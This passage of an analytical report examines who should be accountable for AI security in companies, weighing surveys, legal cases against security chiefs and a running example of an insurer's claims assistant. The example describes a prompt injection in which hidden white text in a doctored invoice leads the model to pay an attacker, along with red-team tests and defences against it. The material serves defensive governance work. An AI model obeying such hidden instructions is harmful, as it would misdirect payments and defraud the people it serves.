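The figure for the largest companies also rests on very few people. Seven per cent of 73 is five CISOs, so one more or one fewer would move the result by more than a percentage point. The 95 per cent interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true share in about 95 of every 100 samples, runs from roughly 3 to 15 per cent.

For the middle group the interval is about 7 to 16 per cent, and for the smallest companies 21 to 32 per cent. CISOs at companies under $1 billion are therefore very probably in charge of AI governance more often than CISOs at bigger ones. The difference between the middle group and the largest companies could easily be due to chance, as could the chief AI officer's lead of about three people over the CIO at the largest companies. The intervals assume that IANS picked its CISOs at random, but CISOs chose whether to answer the survey,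 so the real uncertainty is greater.

Small companies may give AI governance to the CISO because they have few other executives, while very large ones can afford a chief AI officer. This seems a reasonable explanation of the pattern, though IANS's figures don't show whether it is right. Adding the companies that chose the CISO, the CIO or the chief AI officer (where Hinton gives a figure) to those with nobody in charge accounts for only about two thirds of each of the three groups. Most of the remaining companies presumably gave the job to another executive.

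### The head of AI security

Of 73 companies with revenue of $10 billion or more, 65 per cent have assigned a head of AI security, a security leader who looks after AI risk. About 13 of the companies (18 per cent) have made this a separate job, while 47 per cent have added it to another leadership job.

Coker (2026), in *Head of AI Security Roles Surge in Large Organizations*, reports that 9 per cent of companies with $1 billion to $10 billion in revenue have a head of AI security, as do 6 per cent of those with less revenue. Hinton also gives 6 per cent for the smallest companies, but only for dedicated roles, and adds that another 38 per cent combine the role with other duties. Coker therefore appears to count all heads of AI security at the largest companies but only full-time ones elsewhere. If both kinds are counted throughout, 65 per cent of the largest companies and 44 per cent of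 the smallest have the role, a gap of 21 percentage points rather than 59.

The role is probably spreading, but nobody has measured how fast. IANS first asked its AI questions in 2026, so there are no earlier figures for comparison. Nick Kakolowski, who directs research there, told Hinton that head of AI security was the new role respondents mentioned most often, including in write-in answers. Steve Martano of Artico Search told Coker that AI is "creating a premium" for leaders who understand technical security, risk and the business. He may well be right, but his firm makes money by recruiting such leaders.

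A head of AI security need not be accountable for the outcome. At most 7 per cent of the largest companies leave AI governance with the CISO, while 65 per cent have a head of AI security, so at least 58 per cent have a head of AI security but do not leave governance with the CISO. This arrangement can work. At the insurer, the deputy CISO might take the title, choose the tests and report the results to the chief AI officer, who decides whether to launch. But if she can neither delay the launch nor lower the payment limit, she is responsible for the testing and somebody else is accountable for the decision. IANS counted titles, so its figure does not cover the powers that come with them.

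Boards have been slower to set up their own oversight. Of the largest companies, 21 per cent have a fully working board committee on AI ethics or responsible AI, compared with 9 per cent of the rest. Depending on company size, 43 to 48 per cent have no plans for one.

### Companies with nobody in charge

Between 15 and 19 per cent of the CISOs in the IANS survey said that no single executive was accountable for AI governance. Coker gives the range as 14 to 19 per cent. The share hardly varies with company size, which is a little surprising, since larger companies have more executives to choose from and more specialists to advise them.

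Estimates from other surveys range from about 10 to 39 per cent, but they count different things. In Zeltser and Yu's survey, a quarter of respondents reported no single accountable person. One in eight said that several leaders shared accountability with no primary owner, and another one in eight said that their organisation had not settled the matter. Acuvity's 10 per cent covers only shared responsibility, and its published answers include no category for companies that had not assigned the job to anyone. The highest figure, 39 per cent, comes from Mindgard's survey of attendees at a security conference, who could apparently give more than one answer, since the shares add up to 125 per cent.

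In ISACA's poll, 20 per cent did not know who was responsible. An auditor may not know this even when the organisation has an accountable executive. Still, it would be a problem during an attack if the people running the system did not know whom to call. In the same poll, 56 per cent did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident, and 32 per cent thought they could do it within an hour. Many respondents probably don't operate AI systems, so the 56 per cent doesn't measure how many companies would be slow to react.

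Articles often repeat that 73 per cent of organisations have internal conflict over who owns AI security. The figure comes from HiddenLayer (2026), which sells AI security products. Its press release describes a survey of 250 IT and security leaders, but the web page for the same report, HiddenLayer's *AI Threat Landscape 2026* (2026), refers to research from more than 500 security professionals. The year before, 76 per cent had reported "ongoing internal debate" about which teams should control AI security, according to CIO Influence's *HiddenLayer AI Threat Landscape Report Reveals AI Breaches on the Rise*.

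A debate is much milder than a conflict. The 76 per cent could include a company where AppSec and the data scientists argued for an afternoon about who should test a model and then settled it. The change from 76 to 73 per cent is also well within the range of chance for samples of 250. HiddenLayer's surveys are fair evidence that disagreement is common among the leaders it reached, but they can't be used to work out how many companies lack an accountable person, because people also argue about decisions that somebody has already made.

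### Leaders and practitioners

SANS asked senior security leaders and practitioners an identically worded question about AI risk management, and 50 per cent of the leaders reported a formal programme, compared with 36 per cent of the practitioners. Bromiley therefore calls the gap a real difference in perception. He adds that a programme governs little if the people doing the work cannot see it.

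He has a good point about invisible programmes, but the evidence for the gap is weaker than it looks. Only 57 leaders answered, against 536 practitioners, so the data are consistent with a true difference of anything from almost zero to about 28 percentage points. SANS also surveyed the leaders separately, so the two groups may not work for the same companies, and the leaders' organisations may really have more programmes. Matching each CISO with staff from the same company would settle that.

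Bromiley also reports that 44 per cent of leaders said their organisation was still in the early stages of writing AI policy, and infers that some of these leaders had claimed to have a formal programme too. But the two groups need not overlap, since this 44 per cent and the 50 per cent who claimed a formal programme add up to less than 100.

The security company Heimdal ran a larger survey, of 1,000 IT professionals in Britain and the United States, and also found that leaders were more confident than staff. TechRound reports that 29 per cent of senior American executives thought their organisation had AI risk under control, compared with 7 per cent of the mid-level staff who manage it. In Britain the figures were 18 and 11 per cent. Heimdal asked about confidence rather than about a programme, so its survey did not repeat the SANS result exactly, but it adds to the evidence that leaders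 view AI security more favourably than their staff do. If so, the IANS figures, which come only from CISOs, may understate how often accountability is unclear to more junior staff.

### Whether naming someone leads to better controls

Zeltser reports that respondents whose organisations had not yet established who was accountable for AI security were about twice as likely to report no dedicated control for any AI asset as those whose CISO was accountable. A dedicated control is a protection set up for one kind of asset, such as the credentials an agent uses.

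Accountability could plausibly produce that result. If the insurer makes its CISO accountable for the claims assistant, she has a reason to ask what protects it and the authority to pay for any missing protections. When nobody is accountable, departments can leave the problem to one another, as they did with the doctored invoice.

One in eight of just over 300 respondents is only about 40 people, however, which Zeltser himself calls a small group. As a hypothetical example, if 30 per cent of them (12 of 40) had no dedicated control, compared with 15 per cent (21 of 140) of respondents whose CISO was accountable, the rate would be twice as high. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that ratio would run from about 1.1 to 3.7, so the true effect could be anything from slight to very large.

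The comparison also relies on the same respondents to report both who is accountable and what controls exist. Someone at a large company who does not know who is accountable may not know what controls it has either, and would then report neither. An asset without a dedicated control may also still be protected. Zeltser and Yu found that organisations most often secured AI with the general-purpose security tools they already had. For instance, fewer than half of those with AI-generated code had a dedicated control for it, but an ordinary code scanner may catch many of the same flaws.

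Even with perfect data, something else could explain why accountable executives and AI controls are found together. A bank with a large security budget and a strict regulator may name an executive and buy controls for the same reasons, without either leading to the other. A company that has barely started with AI may have needed neither so far. A company could also buy a monitoring tool first and then have to decide who will read its alerts. Zeltser thinks that many of the organisations without settled accountability have not yet deliberately decided how to secure AI, which would mean that the post is empty because of that indecision.

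Other surveys have the same weakness. The Cloud Security Alliance calls mature governance the strongest predictor of readiness for AI. In its survey, 46 per cent of organisations with comprehensive policies reported early use of AI agents, compared with 12 per cent of those still writing theirs. Companies that are serious about AI probably do both, rather than adopting agents because they have a policy.

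In a smaller IANS study, CISOs with mature AI security programmes rated their present AI risk at 3.7 out of 10 on average, while those with immature programmes rated it at 7.8 (Security Today, 2026). The same CISOs judged both the programme and the risk, so those who are proud of their programme will tend to report a low risk. Okoone's *Better AI security today does not guarantee confidence about tomorrow* notes that CISOs who were pessimistic about the next two years also reported weaker ownership of governance, but rightly warns that such associations cannot establish a cause. IANS's *CISO data reveals temporary AI risk confidence* cites separate IANS benchmark data in which 66 per cent of CISOs had a dedicated AI policy, yet 71 per cent had not tested their AI systems. Having a policy therefore doesn't guarantee testing, and naming an executive as accountable may not either.

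An experiment could test whether making one person accountable for AI security improves it. Researchers would recruit companies that run AI systems but have nobody accountable for securing them. A randomly chosen half would name one person immediately, with a budget and the power to switch a system off, and the rest would wait a year. At the start and end of that year, outside testers who did not know which group each company was in would try the same attacks on all of them, such as an invoice with hidden instructions. They would record how many attacks succeeded and how long each company took to notice. Random assignment would make the groups similar in wealth, regulation and quality of management, and the tests would measure security directly instead of relying on companies' own reports.

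If naming someone cut the share of companies that failed such a test from 30 to 15 per cent, the researchers would need about 120 companies in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Recruiting that many would be hard, particularly because half of them would have to leave a known gap open for a year. A large corporate group could run a smaller version among its subsidiaries, as long as they did not all share one platform, because a fix for one would then protect the others.

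A cheaper study would follow the same companies for several years and record when each one named an accountable person and when it introduced each control. The case for naming someone would be considerably stronger if controls usually followed the appointment and did not appear over the same period at similar companies that had appointed nobody. A new chief executive who cared about security could still have caused both the appointment and the controls. Zeltser and Yu call their 2026 survey the first wave, so later waves could begin to provide this evidence if they return to the same organisations.

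## The case for holding the security chief accountable

A company that wants one person to answer for AI security will probably think of the CISO first, because many CISOs already answer for security in general. Fastly, which sells web delivery and security services, surveyed 2,000 IT decision makers for *The AI Speed Tax* and found that 73 per cent of organisations put responsibility for breaches on the CISO. Far fewer leave AI governance to the CISO, even among the smaller companies in Hinton's figures. The two surveys had different questions and respondents, but many CISOs would probably take the blame for an attack on an AI system that somebody else governs.

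IANS's *The CISO's Expanding AI Mandate* (2026) states the case most bluntly: "The AI mission belongs to the CISO". It argues that security leaders have a "unique combination of technical depth, risk management expertise, and cross-functional perspective". IANS sells research to CISOs, who will like that conclusion, so the case has to rest on what a CISO can do that the other candidates can't.

### What the CISO brings

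The doctored invoice passed through an upload form, an application, a model and a payment system, and different people looked after each one. The CISO's monitoring team is the most likely of the insurer's staff to collect records from all four. theCUBE Research, an analyst firm, treats this visibility as the foundation for consistent controls and for holding people to account. A data scientist can know the model much better than the CISO and still never see what the payment system did.

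Companies don't have much of this overview for AI agents yet. Arkose Labs, which sells protection against bots, surveyed 300 business leaders in February 2026. Only 26 per cent were very confident that they could prove an agent had caused an incident, as Stojan (2026) reports in *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?*.

The CISO also leads the response to an attack. If the claims assistant starts paying strangers, her staff must respond, so she has good reason to ask before the launch how to switch it off. But other teams do a lot of the work. Marshall Erwin, Fastly's CISO, reports that in his company's survey, IT operations help manage incidents at 69 per cent of organisations and cybersecurity teams at 64 per cent (Erwin (2026), in *CISO Accountability Needs an Operating Model, Not a Liability Shield*).

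Perhaps the best argument is that the CISO is independent of product deadlines. The head of claims wants the assistant running, the development managers have promised a date, and the data scientists have an accuracy target. The CISO has no such stake in the launch. Microsoft relied on a similar separation when its central team reviewed products that other teams were in a hurry to ship. The CISO is less independent where security is part of the IT department, because the CISO's boss may have promised the launch date.

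CISOs also already have the board's attention. In Proofpoint's *The risk has moved* (2026), 85 per cent of the 1,600 CISOs surveyed said that their board saw eye to eye with them on cybersecurity. Directors are more critical. AlbanyCEO's *New Report Reveals Key Gaps in Board-CISO Strategic Dialogue on Cyber Risks* (2026) describes a survey in which 82 per cent of directors rated CISOs' reporting on regulatory trends satisfactory or excellent, but only 47 per cent said the same of their ability to explain the impact of evolving threats. The lower figure matters more here because attacks on AI are an evolving threat.

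Forrester's *CISOs Have Plenty Of Work To Do In An AI-Driven Future* predicts that when AI agents cause breaches or financial harm, accountability in many companies will "land squarely with the CISO". If colleagues are going to blame the security chief whatever her formal role, she may as well accept accountability for AI security formally and negotiate for the powers that should go with it.

Working CISOs who argue for a bigger role tend to claim less than IANS does. Great Gu, the China CISO of the consumer health company Haleon, writes in *The CISO's new privacy mandate in enterprise AI governance* that AI usually enters a company through a practical business request rather than a well-designed process. Gu adds that security leaders have to help turn principles into controls the company can enforce. This supports involving the CISO early, but not making the CISO answer for everything. Erwin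 accepts accountability for the risks "within their remit" but not for every decision that contributes to an incident. Even IANS concedes that bias, regulation and transparency reach beyond the usual scope of cybersecurity. The case is therefore best limited to making the CISO accountable for AI security, while somebody else may well run AI governance.

### Eight rows with one name

Applied strictly, this view would put the CISO in all eight entries of the insurer's empty "Accountable" column. The table also shows what the CISO would have to control in each case and who controls it at the insurer today.

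| Task | Accountable | What she would need to control | Who controls it today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting training data | CISO | Which past claims go into the training set | Data science |
| Checking the model's origin | CISO | Whether the insurer may buy or use a given model | Data science, chief information officer |
| Limiting what the assistant may do | CISO | Its credentials and its payment ceiling | CISO for credentials, head of claims for the ceiling |
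| Handling hostile input | CISO | Developers' time | Development managers |
| Testing by attack | CISO | Whether a failed test stops the launch | AppSec can delay, head of claims decides |
| Monitoring | CISO | Access to the assistant's logs | Mostly the CISO |
| Responding to an incident | CISO | The power to switch the assistant off | CISO, with head of claims |
| Accepting the remaining risk | CISO | Whether the project goes ahead at all | Head of claims |

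The security chief has most of what she needs for monitoring and incident response. If she were also held accountable for the rest of AI security, she would be answering, at least partly, for other people's decisions.

*Cybersecurity at AI Speed Requires Synchronization*, by the consultancy BCG, describes a gentler arrangement in which the CISO sets the overall framework and can hold others to it, while technology teams are "responsible and accountable" for implementing many of the policies. At the insurer, the CISO might be accountable for the rule that the assistant never pays an account missing from the customer's policy, and the head of development for building that rule into the payment tool. This in effect splits the task in two, so each part still has one accountable person. The drawbacks are a longer table and some arguments after an incident about whether the rule was bad or the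 developers built it badly.

### Accountability without authority

Accountability includes the power to decide how the work is done, so many CISOs can't be accountable for AI security, even if their job descriptions say they are. The consultancy Echelon Cyber points out that no CISO has sole authority over all the decisions involved. Most CISOs aren't involved when procurement picks an AI tool or a business unit decides what to use it for.

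At the insurer, the data scientists choose the training data and an outside supplier makes the underlying model. The head of claims pushes for a launch date, and the CISO's budget may have been set before anyone proposed the assistant. Suppose the CISO thinks a person should approve every new payee, and the head of claims thinks this would make the assistant pointless. If she can't insist on approval, she can write a warning and keep a copy. The warning may protect her later, but it doesn't make the payment tool any harder to abuse.

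Naming the CISO can also make other people less careful. According to Gartner's *FAQs Evolving Insights on AI Risk and Governance for CISOs*, companies tend to miss risks from suppliers because the business owners accountable for those risks expect the cybersecurity function to deal with them. The insurer's head of claims made much the same mistake by assuming that security had cleared the assistant. If the CISO's name had been in all eight rows, that assumption would have looked reasonable.

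CISOs also have a lot to do already. Of the 650 surveyed for Splunk's *The CISO Report*, 85 per cent said they were now responsible for DevSecOps, and 67 per cent for securing connected devices and industrial systems. Oxford Economics' *The CISO Report 2026* (2026), based on the same survey, describes the role as expanding faster than most CISOs can keep up with. A CISO this stretched will hand AI security to a deputy, who has even less say over the launch.

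Deloitte defines the CISO's job more narrowly. It sees the job as mainly making sure that the company can see AI risks across departments, contain them and step in when necessary, rather than preventing or owning every risk. That definition fits the rows where the CISO already has the authority, but it doesn't settle who is accountable for the others.

### Money and staff

In the Proofpoint survey, 79 per cent of CISOs said they had to manage AI risks without a proportional increase in resources or expertise, and 77 per cent said that people expected too much of them. The complaint about AI resources is more believable because 86 per cent of the same CISOs called their general resources adequate, which heads of department have little incentive to say. If everybody answered both questions, at least 65 per cent must have said both that their general resources were adequate and that their resources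 or expertise had not grown in proportion to AI risks.

The 79 per cent is an average across 16 very different countries. Censuswide, which ran the survey for Proofpoint (2026) in May, interviewed 100 CISOs in each, so Singapore counts for as much as the United States. In Britain the figure was 72 per cent. Proofpoint's own resident CISO, Patrick Joyce, says in Jones (2026), *CISOs are feeling the security burden of accelerated AI use*, that CISOs have a significant role "but they can't own the risk alone", which counts against the view that the job belongs to security.

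Overall security budgets are growing. BCG puts the growth in cyber spending at 12 per cent in 2025, against an expected 7 per cent, and attributes much of the continuing increase to the need to secure AI. Hospitality Net's *CISO Benchmark Report Finds AI Driving New Era of Cybersecurity Risk* reports that security budgets at retail and hospitality companies rose from 0.57 to 0.75 per cent of revenue, which it calls modest, although it is an increase of nearly a third. CISOs could still be right that their work has grown faster than their budgets.

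It is harder to tell how much of the money goes to securing AI. Stojan reports that the leaders Arkose surveyed spend on average 6 per cent of their security budgets on risk from AI agents, and that 97 per cent expected a serious incident involving agents within a year. Six per cent might be plenty for a company with two agents that can only read documents, even if it sounds low next to that expectation. Money may not be the main shortage. In a survey that the Cloud Security Alliance describes, respondents put lack of budget near the bottom of their list of obstacles and lack of knowledge near the top, though the survey was about defending against AI-powered attacks rather than securing AI. Proofpoint asked about "resources or expertise" together, so its 79 per cent figure doesn't show which was lacking.

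The best evidence that authority matters to CISOs comes from a survey of 113 CISOs that IANS and Artico Search ran in April and May 2026, on which the Okoone article is based. *CISOs say AI risk falls with stronger security programmes* (Lagonsin, 2026) compares CISOs who were optimistic about managing AI risk over the next two years with those who were pessimistic.

| What the CISOs reported | Optimists | Pessimists |
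|---|---|---|
| They control the AI security budget | 81% | 50% |
| Their company has clearly defined who owns AI governance | 74% | 40% |
| Senior leaders understand AI risk fairly well or better | 80% | 48% |
| Their security team is fully staffed | 41% | 9% |

These groups are small, and if they were about equal in size, the 31-point gap on budgets could plausibly be anything from about 14 to 48 points. Confident CISOs may also be confident simply because they work for well-run companies. Half of the pessimists controlled their budget, so budget control alone doesn't seem to be enough to make a CISO confident.

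### Joe Sullivan and Uber

CISOs are also wary of the job because they fear being held personally responsible for a breach. Two American cases, neither involving AI, did much to create that fear.

Uber hired Joe Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor, as its chief security officer in 2015. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects US consumers, was investigating a 2014 breach in which a hacker used a login key left in publicly visible code. Sullivan testified to the FTC about Uber's security. In October 2016, hackers got in by much the same route. They stole personal details of 57 million customers and information on 600,000 drivers, according to The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*.

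Judge McKeown (2025), in *United States of America v. Joseph Sullivan*, describes what Sullivan did next. Nobody at Uber told the FTC about the breach. Sullivan and some colleagues tracked down the hackers and got them to sign a non-disclosure agreement that presented the theft as research under Uber's bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. Uber paid them $100,000. Sullivan later approved statements to the FTC that Uber's stored data was encrypted, although the breach had shown that some of it was not. In 2017 he falsely told a new chief executive that the hackers had downloaded nothing. The chief executive found out, fired him and made the breach public.

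A jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's proceeding and of misprision of a felony, which means knowing about a felony and concealing it. In 2023 a judge sentenced him to three years' probation. The appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025 and issued an amended opinion that November. By the time of Sullivan's *Petition* (2026) to the US Supreme Court, the remaining dispute was the technical question of whether the judge should have explicitly told the jury that his conduct had to be connected to the FTC's proceeding. The court's *Order List* (2026) for 29 June shows that the justices declined to hear the case, so the conviction stands.

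Sullivan's crime was concealment. Prosecutors did not charge him with letting hackers in, and the 2014 breach happened before he arrived. Sullivan argued that he had informed Uber's chief executive at the time, Travis Kalanick, a defence other CISOs might plan to rely on. McKeown dismisses the argument in a footnote as unsupported by law. Uber had a duty to tell the FTC, and informing Kalanick did not discharge it.

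### Tim Brown and SolarWinds

SolarWinds sells software for managing computer networks. In 2020 it emerged that attackers had hidden malicious code in its updates, which carried the code to customers. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, brought a civil suit against the company and its CISO, Tim Brown. In an amended complaint, quoted in NYU Law's *Defendant Name*, the SEC alleged "long-standing, pervasive, systemic, and material cybersecurity deficiencies" and misleading statements about them.

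In July 2024 the court dismissed most of the case. The surviving claims against Brown concerned the Security Statement, the company's published description of its security practices. Mondaq's *SEC Dismisses Cyber Disclosure Case Against SolarWinds and CISO* explains that the SEC had alleged enough about his state of mind and his part in promoting the statement for the fraud claims to go forward. The court rejected the claims over what SolarWinds told investors after the attack. It also refused to apply the rules on internal accounting controls to cybersecurity. Doing so would have brought the SEC closer to policing weak security itself.

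The parties reported a settlement in principle in July 2025. On 20 November they ended the case with prejudice, so the SEC can't bring the same claims again. The SEC's notice, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), says that the SEC acted "in the exercise of its discretion" and that the decision does not necessarily reflect the agency's position on any other case. The parties' filing does not explain what had changed, according to McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025).

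SecureWorld's *The Sun Sets on the SolarWinds Lawsuit by the SEC* reports that SolarWinds called the result a "vindication". That slightly overstates it, because no court decided whether the Security Statement was false. But nobody found Brown liable for anything either, and he still spent two years as a defendant. Even a CISO who understands the law well may want to avoid that.

Both cases were about what a security chief allegedly said or hid, and nobody was punished merely because of a breach. With AI, security chiefs may therefore put themselves at risk by giving false assurances. If the CISO approves a statement on the insurer's website that it tests its claims assistant against attack, knowing that nobody has, she takes a bigger personal risk than by failing to foresee the white text on the invoice. Such statements would be easy to get wrong, since most organisations in IANS's benchmark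 had not tested their AI systems.

### Powers to go with the job

Defenders of CISO accountability mostly accept that CISOs have too little authority and propose giving them more. TechTarget's *Unclear AI risk ownership could leave CISOs in familiar scapegoat role* (2026) reports experts' advice that CISOs' authority must match their accountability. In practice, that could mean a budget, the right to block a release, a written record of who accepted which risk, and legal protection.

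The right to block matters most, because without it the CISO's independence from deadlines achieves little. It has to include switching off a running system or cutting its credentials, since the supplier may change the model months after launch. The danger is that the CISO will be too cautious and block some things the insurer ought to do, because she suffers if the assistant pays a fraud ring but gains almost nothing if honest customers get their money a week sooner. One remedy is to let the chief executive overrule her in writing and become the risk owner for that decision.

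A budget lets the security chief pay for testing and monitoring without asking the department she is checking, but it doesn't give her any say over the training data.

The written record would settle the argument about new payees by showing that the CISO asked for a human check, that the head of claims refused, and on what date. Such a record helps a CISO who has been candid. It would also damage one whose public statements contradict it, which is a reason to keep such records. Legal cover, such as insurance or a company promise to pay for lawyers, would have been useful to somebody in Brown's position, but it could not have undone Sullivan's conviction.

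In Fastly's survey, 94 per cent of organisations were making policy changes around CISO liability. Many of the changes were constructive, such as clearer roles and more board involvement, but others concentrated on legal protection and disclosure. Erwin writes that these measures have their place but "do not patch systems", and worries that companies are putting too much into them. 43 per cent of organisations said that ownership of incidents was clear, and another 43 per cent said that it was not.

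Erwin proposes matching responsibility to authority before an incident. CISOs would answer for the risks in their remit, and the teams that control the systems, budgets and decisions behind a risk would answer for their part of it. After an incident, a board would have to ask whether the CISO had spotted the risk, whether the company had given the CISO the means to deal with it and, if the company had put off acting, who had accepted the risk.

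Some of Erwin's figures are weaker than the argument. Half of the companies that describe themselves as "AI-first" lacked clear accountability, compared with 23 per cent of the others. Among the AI-first companies, 44 per cent said that attackers had directly exploited AI in their latest incident, compared with 6 per cent of the others. Companies that use little AI give attackers little of it to exploit, so unclear accountability may not explain this difference. Erwin also reports that 62 per cent of respondents think shared responsibility speeds up incident response, but that is their opinion rather than a measurement.

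The argument doesn't depend on those numbers. If the insurer's board asked who had accepted the risk of paying new payees without a human check, the correct answer would be the head of claims, who wanted the assistant and could have changed the rule. Giving the CISO every power in the table would change that answer, but she would then be deciding how the insurer pays its claims, which the head of claims knows much more about.

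## The case for holding developers and data scientists accountable, with AppSec supporting them

The people who build the claims assistant already make many of the decisions that a CISO would need to control. Developers decide whether the application reads hidden text in an invoice and which payments the payment tool rejects. Data scientists decide which past claims the model learns from. Some therefore argue that the builders should be accountable for security, while AppSec gives them tools, tests and advice.

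The insurer would still need to name the people accountable, probably its development lead for the application and its data science lead for the model. Their staff would be responsible for particular tasks.

### Why the builders

The doctored invoice worked because of a few design decisions, such as passing hidden text to the model and letting the model choose the account to pay. Developers may have made these decisions in a week, without anyone outside the team knowing there was anything to decide. A CISO can forbid payments to strangers, but only someone who knows where the payment tool gets its account numbers can see that this design breaks the rule.

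Builders can also fix such problems most easily, at least early on. While they are designing the payment tool, they can add a check on the payee in a few lines of code. After launch, they have to change a tool in daily use, test it again and placate claims staff who rely on paying new accounts. The difference can be larger with training data. Before training, data scientists can remove a fraud ring's claims by deleting some records, but afterwards they may have to retrain the model. The argument is weaker for system prompts and input filters, which a developer can often change in an afternoon at any stage.

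The third argument is that people learn from mistakes they have to deal with. Its best-known slogan, "You build it, you run it," comes from Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer. He used it in a 2006 interview, *A Conversation with Werner Vogels*, when asked what Amazon had learned from rebuilding its website. Each service had one team that designed, built and operated it. Vogels said this had greatly improved quality, because developers saw every day how their software behaved and what customers thought of it.

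Vogels was talking about quality in general, and developers get much less feedback about security. If a service crashes at night, its developers hear about it that night. But an attacker can use a weakness for months without anyone noticing, and a weakness that no attacker has found yet produces no signal. A team that runs its own software will therefore learn about security mainly if somebody deliberately attacks the software and reports what they found.

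Amazon also had to change its software before it could hold teams accountable for it. According to Vogels, the old website was one large program whose parts shared resources, so no part had a clear owner. The insurer has some of the same problem. Its developers control the payment tool, but other departments use the payment system behind it and a supplier makes the underlying model.

### Microsoft tries again

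Microsoft gave its developers security duties in 2004, but hackers still broke into its email service in May and June 2023. The hackers, probably a Chinese group, got into the mailboxes of more than 500 people and 22 organisations. GeekWire reports that a US government review board later called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate".

Microsoft started its Secure Future Initiative in late 2023 and went further after the board's criticism. In May 2024 Satya Nadella, the chief executive, told employees to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority, even if that delayed new features. In August the company made security part of everyone's performance review. By December every employee had a defined security priority to discuss with their manager, according to Microsoft (2025). CIO Dive reports that the company also gave 22,000 people in product development a toolkit for designing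 secure products. *Updates in two of our core priorities* (Nadella, 2026) still lists security as a core priority, now alongside quality.

The memo announcing the reviews says every employee will "be accountable for" prioritising security. In the stricter sense, most of them are responsible rather than accountable, because a junior developer can't decide how much time her team spends on it. Microsoft also put a deputy CISO in each engineering division and tied part of senior executives' pay to security. The review board had asked for senior leaders to be held accountable. Microsoft thus judges builders on security but doesn't leave the outcome to them.

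Geller (2026), in *Accountability, oversight and AI*, reports that Microsoft's leaders say they are seeing results. Microsoft credits executive pay with measurable improvements, especially in keeping passwords and keys out of stored code. In Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), three of the programme's objectives had reached their target, three were nearly complete and twelve had made significant progress. These are the company's own judgements, and they mostly concern protections it has installed, so they can't show how many attacks failed as a result. It is even harder to attribute the progress to performance reviews, because the company was tightening central controls at the same time. GeekWire notes that reviews affect bonuses but that Microsoft did not specify how much the security part could count. Its weight matters because developers will soon notice if they are penalised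 more for missing a deadline than for missing a flaw.

### One release of the assistant

Suppose the insurer wants the assistant to pay garages directly instead of reimbursing customers. The development lead calls a meeting of developers, a data scientist and somebody from claims to model the threats. They trace an invoice from upload to payment and ask at each point who could interfere, what that person would gain and what would stop them. They note that any customer can upload an invoice, that the model may follow instructions written in it, and that the payment could go to a fake garage. They agree on a countermeasure for each threat and name the person who will build it.

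AppSec supplies a template for payment tools. The template takes the payee's account from a list of approved garages and ignores any account number the model produces. It also gives the tool a short-lived credential with a payment limit. AppSec also provides 500 test invoices with instructions hidden in white type, in photographs or in the file's description. The developers build on the template, and the data scientists check the garage invoices they will use to adapt the model. The tests run automatically after every change.

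A security champion, in this case a developer on the team who did not write the payment code, then reviews the result. She compares the code with the list of threats and looks for departures from the template, such as code that lets the model choose between garages with similar names. She can ask for a correction or call in AppSec, but she can't accept the risk on the insurer's behalf.

Next, an AppSec engineer or a red team (people who act as attackers) attacks a copy of the system that holds no real money. Suppose the model follows 12 of the 500 hidden instructions, or 2.4 per cent. The payment tool blocks all 12 because the accounts are not on the approved list. Then a tester registers a fake garage on the insurer's website, gets it onto the approved list within a day and receives a payment.

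The team now has to fix the problem or escalate it. The registration page belongs to another team, so the development lead asks that team's manager for a proper check on new garages and holds the release until it is in place. The data scientists adapt the model again, and this time it follows none of the 500 instructions. If the test invoices were a random sample of possible attacks, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.6 per cent (the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence). Real attackers can also invent methods that the test left out. The builders report the remaining risk to the head of claims, because they have no authority to accept it themselves.

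After launch, the developers receive the alerts from the payment tool. They repeat the tests whenever somebody changes the prompt or the tools, or the supplier changes the model.

### What each group can answer for

Developers connect the model to its tools, and some of their protections work regardless of what the model does. A correctly built payment tool rejects payments to any account that isn't on its list, even if the invoice leads the model to request such a payment. The insurer can reasonably hold its development lead accountable for whether the tool does this.

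Data scientists shape the model, but they can usually only change how likely an attack is to succeed. If the insurer demanded a model that nobody could ever fool, it would be holding its data science lead accountable for something nobody can deliver. She can be accountable for knowing where the training data came from, measuring how often attacks succeed and reporting when a new version does worse. Building such checks into data preparation, model training and release is called MLSecOps, by analogy with DevSecOps.

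Stronger protection can also make a model perform worse. *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (Mink, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) notes that defences with formal guarantees often reduce accuracy or make a model more complex. The data science lead can estimate how many honest claims the assistant would misjudge as a result, but the claims department should help decide whether that is too many.

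| Task | What developers can do | What data scientists can do | Accountable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting training data | Record where each claim came from | Find and remove suspicious claims | Data science lead |
| Checking the model's origin | Block any version that nobody has approved | Test the model for odd behaviour | Data science lead |
| Limiting what the assistant may do | Build the payment ceiling and the payee check | Little | Development lead |
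| Handling hostile input | Strip hidden text from uploads | Make the model less likely to obey it | Development lead |
| Testing by attack | Run AppSec's tests on every change | Measure how often the model fails | Development lead |
| Monitoring | Log every use of a tool | Watch for unusual patterns in decisions | Development lead |
| Responding to an incident | Switch off the assistant and repair it | Trace bad data and retrain | Development lead |
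| Accepting the remaining risk | Describe it | Estimate it | Neither |

The builders can contribute to every row, but several tasks also need other people. Fraud investigators know which old claims were padded, the CISO's team can watch for attacks around the clock, and claims staff have to set the payment ceiling and recover any lost money.

### What AppSec answers for

If AppSec only advises, its lead should still be accountable for the quality of its templates, tests, reviews and advice. Otherwise AppSec could hand out poor tools and blame the developers who used them. For example, the AppSec lead answers for a flaw in the team's payment template, but the development lead answers if developers bypassed a sound template. If AppSec reviews the assistant and misses something obvious, its lead answers for the poor review, but the development lead still answers for the product.

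The insurer could check AppSec's work by planting known flaws in a test copy and counting how many AppSec's tools find. It could also count false alarms and measure how long teams wait for an answer. How AppSec delivers its findings also matters. Rajapakse and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the security team tests with its own tools and sends developers the results late, by email or ticket. Developers tend to resist testing done that way.

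### One engineer for ten teams

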